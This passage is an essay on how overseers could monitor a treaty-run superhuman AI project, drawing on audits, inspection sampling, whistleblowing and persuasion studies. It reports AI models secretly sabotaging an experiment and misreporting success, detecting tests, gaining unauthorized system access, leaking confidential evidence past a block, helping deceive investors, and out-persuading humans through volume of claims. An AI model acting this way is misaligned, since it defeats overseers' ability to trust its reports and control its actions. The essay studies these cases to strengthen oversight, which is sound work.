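The computers confirmed that the code proves a certain statement written in Lean, but people had to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities put this check first among their four criteria, and could complete it quickly because the statement was part of Mathlib and experts had already vetted it.

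Small errors in such a statement can matter a great deal. The release also covered a more general form of the hypothesis, which it stated in its own wording. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines that wording and finds two places where "less than" excludes genuine exceptions. "Less than or equal to" would have made the statements false. Still, experts can argue over about twenty lines far more easily than over 17 million.

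Nobody could write the treaty project's mandate in twenty exact lines. The inspectors could turn parts of the ban on secretly working for one member state into precise claims, such as "no file went to an unapproved address" and "two people approved every change to a model." Software could check these claims across a million actions a day. But the project could satisfy all of them and still favor one state by choosing research problems that mattered mainly to that state's armed forces. To notice this, the inspectors would have to know what else the project could have studied and why it did not.

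Claims that something is absent are also harder to check than claims that it is present. A programmer can prove that software has a flaw by demonstrating it, but to prove that it has none, she must cover every case. A formal proof can do this for kinds of flaws that someone has defined, but not for kinds that nobody has thought of.

Overseers should ask the organization to state as many of its claims as possible precisely enough to be proved, and to supply the proofs. Overseers do not need to be able to find the proofs themselves, but they need people who know both the mandate and the technology well enough to write the claims, or at least to notice what the organization's version leaves out.

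### How institutions have coped

Legislatures avoid most of the difficulty of overseeing central banks by judging results. The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 percent, and if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. Members of parliament can tell when a letter is due without a model of the economy. A separate statistics office calculates inflation, so the bank cannot adjust the figure.

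When inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, the bank had clearly missed its target. Energy prices had soared after Russia invaded Ukraine, so members had to weigh the bank's explanation against those of its critics to judge how much of the miss was the bank's fault. The treaty project would be harder to judge, because no figure like the inflation rate measures whether research is safe and impartial.

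The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied more on the organization it oversaw. American law lets it authorize a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf, since it does not have enough staff to examine every part of an airliner. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised around 1,500 Boeing employees working under this arrangement.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first described it to the FAA as a modest change to an existing system. The company later increased the most the software could move part of the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the increase. The software relied on a single sensor, and false readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March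 2019, that killed 346 people.

The FAA's engineers could have understood MCAS if they had examined it closely. But the agency had delegated much of that work to Boeing, which admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA kept formal authority over the aircraft but lost much of its real authority, even though Boeing's engineers were not vastly more able than its own. Congress responded in December 2020 by limiting delegation. The FAA must now review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical design features.

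Legislators can also hire experts, and with good advisers they do not have to be experts themselves. In the column *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, Rusbridger recalls a 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could survive without charging its users, and Zuckerberg had to explain that it ran advertisements. Columnists naturally pick the worst moments, so this exchange may not be typical.

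The US Congress had such advisers in its Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and closed in 1995. A board divided equally between the two parties governed the office, which published about 750 studies. In a 1984 study for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter examined whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could provide the defense against nuclear missiles that President Reagan hoped for. He concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too remote a prospect to base national policy on. Pentagon officials asked the office to withdraw the study, but the office stood by it after having outside experts review it.

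Carter could assess these weapons without being able to build one, partly because he was as good a physicist as the people who favored them. An office staffed only by people could not match superhuman AI in this way, but it could still examine interests, compare forecasts with events and help write exact claims. It would also depend on its legislature's support. Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment to save about $22 million a year, and Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, has since rebuilt only part of that capacity.

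### Testing whether the developers understand their own work

An assembly that questions the director can learn only what she and her staff know, and their knowledge may be shrinking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that AI writes at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

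They also studied open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per line of code fell to 36 percent of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other changes. Comments are a rough measure of review, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add. Work inside the leading companies may also differ.

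Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. The auditors would work inside the company for months and choose what to examine, such as a change in how the company trains a model. They would then call in the responsible staff at short notice for something like a thesis defense, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display material, but not to analyze it or answer questions. Each important part of the design, the code and the research process would need at least one staff member who understood it thoroughly, while good familiarity would be enough for the results. Nobody would have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands.

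After a failed audit, the company would immediately have to pause the release of every system that depended on the work, including internal releases, until the auditors confirmed that someone understood it. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. Staff could appeal to a review board, and the company could not punish them for a poor result, since punishment would encourage them to hide what they did not know.

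The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. If the problem affects only 1 percent of projects, 17 audits have just a 16 percent chance of finding it. Comprehension audits are therefore better at revealing a widespread loss of understanding than at finding one hidden project.

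No company has tried these audits yet, and the auditors might depend on the company for income or continued access. The more basic problem for the treaty project is that the audits test whether people understand the work, so a director secretly working for one member state would pass if she fully understood what she was doing. The audits would at least ensure that some people knew what the project had done and could testify about it.

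Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI-made research to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. While volume is the main problem, a project that fails the test can slow down, document its work better and pass the next time. Once the work is too difficult for any human expert, slowing down will not help, and the auditors could not mark the answers because they are human experts too. The member states would then have to choose between limiting the research to what people can understand and giving up the test.

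## Searching for breaches and waiting for complaints

An inspector who could understand a breach may still never find it. If ten of the treaty project's million daily actions secretly serve one member state, the overseers must either search for those ten or wait for someone who has noticed something to tell them.

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called searching for breaches *police-patrol oversight* and waiting for complaints *fire-alarm oversight*. In police-patrol oversight, a legislature examines some of an agency's activities through audits, inspections and hearings, without knowing whether anything is wrong. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and a right to challenge decisions, and it investigates when one of them complains.

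### Why legislators like alarms

Many scholars in the early 1980s thought that the US Congress neglected oversight because its members rarely searched for breaches. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that members had chosen to wait for complaints because this suited them better. A member who searches spends time on actions that harmed nobody, for which no voter will be thankful, and still misses many harmful ones because the search covers only a sample. A complaint comes from someone with a grievance, so a member who settles it can take the credit, and the complainant has already done most of the searching. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that relying on complaints could serve the public better too, because laws are often vague and complaints show legislators what they should have ruled out.

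Later researchers questioned how rare patrols were. Joel Aberbach's *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990) found that the share of congressional committee days spent on oversight roughly tripled between 1961 and 1983, although some of those hearings probably began with a complaint. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* finds that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

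Others doubted that legislators could believe what they heard. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a dispute between scholars who assume that officials use their expertise to mislead legislators and scholars who assume that oversight is enough to stop them. Lupia and McCubbins argue that the answer depends on who raises the alarm. Legislators can learn from a complaint only if the complainant shares their interests, would be penalized for lying, or has spent money or effort to complain.

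Alarms also work better for people who are organized enough to use them. A trade association will notice a rule that costs its members money, but a harm spread thinly over millions of people may produce no complaints. And an alarm usually goes off after some damage has happened, which is too late if the damage is a stolen model.

### Sampling a million actions

Patrols do not need victims or informers, so they seem the natural choice for the treaty project. Suppose ten of the million actions in a day's log are breaches, and the sixty inspectors draw entries at random and recognize any breach they see.

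| Entries reviewed per day | Chance of finding at least one of the ten | Time per entry, for each inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 29 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2.9 minutes |
| 100,000 | 65% | 17 seconds |
| 259,000 | 95% | 6.7 seconds |

If the inspectors review a share *f* of the log, they miss all ten breaches with probability (1 − *f*)¹⁰. To lower that probability to 5 percent, they must review about 26 percent of everything the project does.

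The odds improve if the project breaks the rules every day. Over 250 working days, a daily sample of 1,000 has a 92 percent chance of turning up at least one breach. A modest patrol would therefore probably expose daily breaches within a year, but it would almost certainly miss breaches that occurred on only one day. The 92 percent figure assumes that inspectors understand what they read well enough to recognize every breach in the sample. If they recognize only one in five, the chance falls to 39 percent.

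They could do better by concentrating on risky actions, such as sending files out of the laboratory or changing who may use a model. If these made up 2 percent of the log and included all ten breaches, a sample of 1,000 risky entries would include at least one breach about 40 percent of the time. Tax offices and financial auditors choose their cases similarly. But the project would learn which kinds of action were checked most, and AI that plans well could try to do the forbidden work using the kinds that make up the other 98 percent.

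### How much inspection deters a breach

Inspectors do not have to find every breach if the risk of discovery is enough to put the director off. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) made this reasoning standard in economics. Let *g* be what she gains from an undetected breach, *L* what she loses if the inspectors catch her, and *p* the chance that they do. On average a breach does not pay if *pL* is at least (1 − *p*)*g*, which means that

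*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, she needs to face a 20 percent chance of discovery.

That chance is the share of activities that the inspectors examine, multiplied by the share of breaches that an examination reveals. If examinations reveal 80 percent of breaches, the inspectors must examine a quarter of all activities. If they reveal only 20 percent, the inspectors must examine everything. Below 20 percent, even examining everything is not enough, and the states would have to raise the penalty. At 10 percent, for example, the director would have to lose nine times what she stood to gain, even if the inspectors examined every activity.

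The calculation assumes that she forfeits the gain if the inspectors catch her. If she keeps it, because a member state already has its copy of the model, the condition becomes *p* ≥ *g*/*L*, or 25 percent. The gain may also be far larger than her loss from dismissal, the worst penalty the assembly can impose. If a member state offered her something worth 50 on the same scale, and she would forfeit it if caught, the required chance of discovery would rise to 93 percent.

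Threatening to dismiss the director would not deter an AI that broke the rules without her knowledge, but it might make her supervise the AI more closely.

### Inspections that the organization sees coming

All these figures assume that the project cannot tell when an inspector is looking. If inspectors examine a quarter of activities and detect 80 percent of the breaches in them, each breach has a 20 percent chance of being detected. If the project foresees nine out of ten inspections and commits no breaches during those, that chance falls to under 3 percent. The inspectors would then have to examine 77 percent of activities to bring it back to 20 percent.

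Overseers can prevent some of this by choosing their sample after the organization has committed to a fixed set of records. In Colorado, counties submit their voting records before state officials roll ten-sided dice in public to select ballots for an audit. The treaty project could likewise deposit a sealed copy of each day's log before inspectors roll dice to choose the entries they will check. The project wouldn't know which entries would be chosen, so it couldn't tidy up only those in advance.

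Choosing inspections at random is less useful when the thing inspected can tell a test from ordinary use. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that used steering, speed and other signs to detect a laboratory emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully only during a test, and on the road they could emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators tested these cars for years and found clean exhaust.

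The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in ordinary driving, with portable equipment in the back. It had not set out to catch Volkswagen. The results, published in 2014, put one Volkswagen at 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and another at 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. In September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation, it admitted using software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

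The university's researchers could get the cars without asking the manufacturer, and they knew which quantity to measure. Outside researchers would have neither advantage with an AI system that never leaves the treaty laboratory.

*Evaluation awareness* is AI researchers' term for an AI system's recognition that it may be in a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI are weakening, and that models now often consider during tests that they might be being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognize tests, but a model can learn to do this without anyone intending it.

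A model that suspects it is being tested can still misbehave. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated jobs and looked for harmful behavior. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a project whose next experiment it had objected to. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing the required data with zeros, letting the experiment finish, and reporting success. The model remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, and it sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, that difference is too small to mean much. Ten of the other eleven models never secretly sabotaged the experiment. The researchers had searched for situations that would produce failures, so the rates do not show how often such sabotage happens in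 normal use.

The model admitted the sabotage when the fictional project leader asked specific questions, such as whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary left out any changes. Inspectors can ask questions like these with little effort, and should, but they will learn nothing from an AI that is prepared to lie outright.

The closest equivalent to a road test for the treaty project would be for inspectors to read a random sample of its real work. An AI that could not tell which of its actions they would read would have to behave well in all of them to be sure of avoiding detection. But the inspectors would still have to recognize a breach if the sample included one.

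### Who would complain?

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, requires a victim who knows about the harm or an insider who has seen the wrongdoing. That person also needs a way to reach the overseers that both sides trust.

A farmer who is refused a subsidy knows it the same day. But if the treaty laboratory secretly worked for one member state, the other eight might not notice for years that they were being harmed. Even victims of a break-in can be unaware of it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic learned this from reviewing its own records rather than from a complaint.

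Complaints are therefore more likely to come from insiders. Insiders who complain take a considerable risk, and an organization with superhuman AI might be very good at working out who they are. The overseers need a channel that does not run through the organization's own computers. They also need a way to confirm that a message comes from a real employee, because anyone with a good language model could send them a convincing fake report.

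Insiders also need legal protection when they report dangers that are not illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary American whistleblower law protects people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that AI researchers worry about are legal. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI gave way after press coverage. The treaty project would have the same gap. Secret work for one state would breach the treaty, but a scientist who reported a permitted experiment as reckless would not be reporting a breach.

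### Former employees before a parliamentary committee

On October 13, 2026, Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, were among four expert witnesses before a British House of Commons committee. According to Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, Kokotajlo called the industry's tolerance of risk "catastrophically high". He also said that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements while at OpenAI, and that some internal research and forecasts had never been allowed outside the company. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous, but said the culture may have changed since he left in late 2024.

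The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for the next hour and officials for the last. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first witnesses as former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and confirms that members immediately put those witnesses' evidence to the companies. Five weeks later, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the absence of any duty to report incidents and too little protection for whistleblowers.

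This process resembles the one McCubbins and Schwartz described. The members did not need their own investigators to learn that something might be wrong, and they responded quickly and in public. But the evidence was mostly about attitudes, which are harder to check than a specific breach, and both men had left OpenAI about two years earlier. People who resign over safety are also likely to be more worried than those who stay. Still, these are not isolated cases. PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, complaining that it and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety.

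### When fewer people know

All of these alarms came from people who had worked on the technology. As AI takes over the work, fewer people will see what happens. Suppose that each person who knows of a breach has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 99 percent. With ten it is 40 percent, and with three it is 14 percent. Real colleagues influence and frighten one another, so the 99 percent figure is too high, but the chance of a report would still fall steeply with fewer people under any reasonable assumptions.

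People can also refuse to take part. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, which the National Assembly had the power to lift. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces, sent troops to the Assembly building. Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reports that he later said he had defied the defense minister's order to drag the lawmakers out, because he judged it clearly illegal. Four days later he told a parliamentary committee that Yoon himself had given him such an order, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*. One of Yoon's lawyers denied this (The Korea Times, 2024), but the Constitutional Court accepted Kwak's account when it removed Yoon from office in April 2025.

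Like Kwak, Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the command that defends the capital, held back. He testified that he had told reinforcements to wait at a bridge instead of coming to the assembly. *Ex-Commander Kwak refutes Yoon's 'warning martial law' claim* (Choi and Lee, 2025) describes an interview in which Kwak credited the restraint of the soldiers on the ground with avoiding bloodshed.

Refusal was only part of the reason that martial law failed. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) recounts how thousands of people blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls, so that 190 lawmakers could vote to lift martial law at about one in the morning. Kwak had also obeyed his first order. But soldiers who hesitated gave the assembly time to vote, and a week later one of their commanders told the assembly what the president had asked for. Obedient machines would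 not have hesitated or testified against the president.

Anthropic has tried to preserve part of this check. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, says that people who seize power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

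Overseers would gain from such refusals, but they could not rely on them. An organization that controls a model can retrain every copy at once, or use a version that never learned to refuse, whereas a government that wants different soldiers has to recruit them one by one. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm which model the organization was using. The document's strictest rules also forbid Claude to assist a seizure of power but don't require it to prevent or report one, so the person who made the request might be the only one who knows that Claude refused.

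### AI systems that report wrongdoing

An AI system that reported breaches could replace some of the missing insiders. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that machines should be able to do this under strict rules. In their design, a system reports through an authorized channel to the organization's own compliance office, an independent auditor or a regulator, and it must start with the compliance office unless the case is urgent. The recipient checks that the system had proper access to the information, that it is alleging real wrongdoing, and that reliable evidence does not contradict the report. The system reports under a pseudonym, and only designated investigators can look up its identity.

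Two of these rules would be risky in the treaty project. If a report goes first to the compliance office, the director will know about it and could alter the records or the AI. And if she controls what counts as reliable evidence, the check for contradictions could reject a true report because it contradicts the false log. Slavkovik and colleagues note that a developer can monitor and modify its system's inner workings, and has good reasons not to build an informer into it. The states would have to require one in the treaty and have its reports sent straight to the inspectors.

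Current models sometimes report wrongdoing without any such arrangement. Lynch and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a fictional Anthropic safety team, where it found that a new model had failed a safety test and that the company was about to publish the result as a success. It told colleagues and then the leadership, who said they had seen the evidence and were going ahead. When the original files later disappeared, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, told her how to get it out, and drafted the question that she posted to researchers at other companies.

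The researchers ran one version of this scenario on 13 models, 20 times each. A model sent confidential information outside by itself in 9 of the 260 runs, and no model did so in more than 3 of its 20. The count leaves out cases in which a model persuaded a person to send the information, which the researchers could not reliably score automatically. Models were also inconsistent in a simulation about fraud. In different runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead his investors, refused to help him, and warned the investors while he was away.

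Even a well-meant leak worries the people who study it. Aengus Lynch, who led the research and was one of the four witnesses in October, asks in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026), "But who is accountable for what Claude just did?" Nobody had told Claude to leak anything. In the same article, Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, warns that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. An official channel would answer much of Lynch's concern. An AI that reports to the inspectors because the treaty requires it is following instructions, and the inspectors decide what happens next.

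They would also need to know that it still worked. They could occasionally plant a harmless breach and see whether a report arrived, but a system that recognized the planted breach might report it and fail to report real ones.

### Too many reports

An AI that reports suspected breaches could produce more reports than inspectors can check properly. Suppose the treaty project's reporting system catches nine of the ten daily breaches and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand. The inspectors would get about 1,000 false reports a day along with the nine real ones. That is manageable, since each inspector would have 17 reports a day and nearly half an hour for each. It is also far better than checking a random sample of the same size, which would contain no breach on 99 days out of 100. But if the system wrongly flagged one harmless action in a hundred, the inspectors would get about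 10,000 false reports a day and have less than three minutes for each.

The organization might deliberately produce false complaints. In 1984, writing a false complaint took at least some effort, and legislators could treat a well-documented one as a sign that the writer was serious. AI can now write thousands, each with its own details and supporting documents. The inspectors could accept complaints only from registered systems and verified employees, and penalize those who knowingly lied. They could also charge a filing fee or require more documents, but that would deter honest people well before it deterred an organization with a data center.

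### What the logs can make up for

A more hopeful argument about the loss of human insiders is that AI agents leave better records than people do. Two officials can agree on something in a corridor without leaving a trace, whereas an agent working through a computer leaves a record of each file it opens and each command it runs, if the organization keeps the log. In the Gemini simulation, the summary described a normal run, but the full record showed the model creating the false data file, which inspectors who received only summaries would have missed.

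Stored records also let overseers search for past breaches. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts of earlier tests, but the search missed a set of transcripts. An outside evaluator's request for records helped expose the omission. Anthropic noticed it in August while gathering those records, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed transcripts. A thorough search can still look in the wrong places, as nuclear inspectors in Iraq discovered with their list of buildings.

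Even a complete log may not show whom the choice of a research problem was meant to benefit. Agents often write out their reasoning as they work, but Lynch and colleagues treat this text with caution because it may not reflect what drove the agent's decision.

The treaty states could get more from the logs by keeping sealed copies outside the laboratory for many years. With better tools, inspectors might later understand entries they can't interpret today, and the director would know that. If a new search each year had a 10 percent chance of exposing an old breach, the chance of discovery within five years would be 41 percent. In the earlier example, a 20 percent chance was enough to deter her, but a penalty five years away may worry her less, and the damage might be irreversible by then.

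## Could AI talk inspectors and parliamentarians out of their judgement?

When the treaty project's inspectors find a suspicious entry, the director will want to explain it. She may also ask the assembly to lift a limit on the project's experiments. Either way, the overseers have to decide while reading her memoranda and listening to her answers, all of which a superhuman AI may have prepared.

### Honest, selective and manipulative argument

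Trying to persuade overseers is not wrong in itself, and an organization that never argued its case would be hard to oversee. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *rational persuasion*, which appeals to reason and sound arguments, from *manipulation*, which misrepresents facts or exploits biases in people's thinking.

Selective argument falls between honest advocacy and manipulation. Suppose the project has run twelve safety tests and three went badly. An honest advocate reports all twelve and explains why it still thinks the limit should be lifted. A selective one describes the nine good results accurately and leaves out the other three. A manipulative one claims that all twelve went well, or flatters an undecided member and hints that her country will fall behind.

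Even honest argument is a problem if only one side has a superhuman advocate. Suppose there are twenty good reasons to lift the limit and twenty equally good reasons to keep it. The director asks her AI to look for reasons to lift it, and it finds eighteen. The assembly's staff look for reasons to keep it and find five. Members then see eighteen reasons to lift the limit and five to keep it, although the question is evenly balanced and nobody has lied or hidden anything. The AI may also make an honest mistake that nobody on the other side is skilled enough to find.

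### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders, with four experiments covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

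| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had at least reached the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
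| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's mind, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, calculated the same way. The 4.1-point lead in the table comes from the coaching experiment alone.

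When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, its lead over them fell from 4.1 points to zero. Normally the AI answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

This suggests that the AI won mostly by making more claims, whether or not they were true. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the more persuasive models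 were also less accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pushed to make more and more factual claims eventually runs out of true ones.

Knowing the subject helped listeners only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among those who knew more. The listeners were ordinary people with some knowledge of a policy, so the difference may understate how much a professional's training would help. But it suggests that an afternoon's briefing would not protect members of the assembly much.

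In the fourth experiment, each listener had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Among listeners who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, no effect on donations was detectable either. This fading would do little to protect an assembly that votes on the day of the hearing.

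### Changing a vote without changing a mind

Overseers vote, sign reports and close investigations, so their opinions matter less than what they do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to persuade some of them to sign real petitions, with their real names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They were more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment they also gave more to the organization behind the petition, but only about 8 pence more on average.

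The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Supplying information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the signatures it produced came mainly from people who already had.

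A test of whether assembly members still hold their old opinions could therefore miss a real effect on their votes. An AI trying to get a limit lifted might have more success getting sympathetic members to turn up and propose lifting it than converting the sceptics. Limiting the flow of facts might protect members' opinions better than their votes.

People do not always act on advice they find convincing. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with an AI adviser or a human adviser, or not discuss it at all. Participants found the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human, but donations did not differ between the three groups. An AI that advises well may not change people's choices if it is not pushing for a particular one.

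### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

All of these experiments made sure that people heard the AI's arguments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave American voters a chatbot they had built, and after four weeks divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the people with the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

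Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. This rarity only partly explains the chatbot's limited effect, since users who gave it more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded than others. When it did bring up basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users were also slightly more likely to call the covert chatbot biased and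 less willing to keep using it.

So the main obstacle was getting a sustained conversation to happen. That is good news for most people, but overseers have to hold such conversations as part of their job. Members of the assembly must question the director, and inspectors must ask the project's staff what an experiment is for. They raise the subject themselves, and they cannot switch to another supplier if the answers seem slanted. The larger figure is therefore probably the better guide to their situation, though this is an inference, since Velez and colleagues studied voters, not officials.

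Realizing that someone was trying to persuade them would not be enough to protect overseers either. Participants rated the open conversation as far more intended to persuade than a neutral chat, but it still swayed them.

### What researchers have not tested on officials

Experiments on real officials are rare, and the best-known one measured whether legislators replied to AI-written letters, not whether the letters changed their minds. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe sending 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators in 2020. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, wrote the rest. According to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*, legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human letters and 15.4 percent of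 the AI ones. At least one legislator became suspicious of a letter from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father.

Kreps and Kriner took a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible. But a legislator's office can reply to a letter the legislator disagrees with, and a staff member may have written the reply. The experiment is better evidence that legislators could mistake fake complaints for real ones than that AI could change their votes.

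Experiments on judges have had mixed results on whether professional training protects people from irrelevant influences. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes one by Spamann and Klöhn, based on a war crimes case, in which judges were more likely than law students to rule for a sympathetic defendant and paid less attention to precedent. In a later experiment by Klerman and Spamann, sympathy did not influence judges, but the law had little influence on them either. No AI tried to persuade the judges in either experiment. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes what was then the first randomized field trial of AI risk assessments in judicial decisions, but the judges in that trial only received a prediction about a defendant and did not face an advocate that could respond to each of their doubts.

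No published experiment appears to have exposed inspectors, auditors, judges or a parliamentary committee to a persuasive AI and measured their official decisions. Nor has anyone tested an advocate that is superhuman at research and strategy as well as at persuasion. Existing results come mostly from short text conversations between strangers, on subjects where the listeners had little to lose.

### How overseers differ from online volunteers

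Expertise probably helps people resist an AI's influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) examined decisions that people made with an AI's advice. In an exploratory finding, those who rated their own expertise higher changed their answers less, even though they reported more moral trust in the AI. But the treaty project's inspectors might be close to novices on the questions where they would most need to resist the AI's influence.

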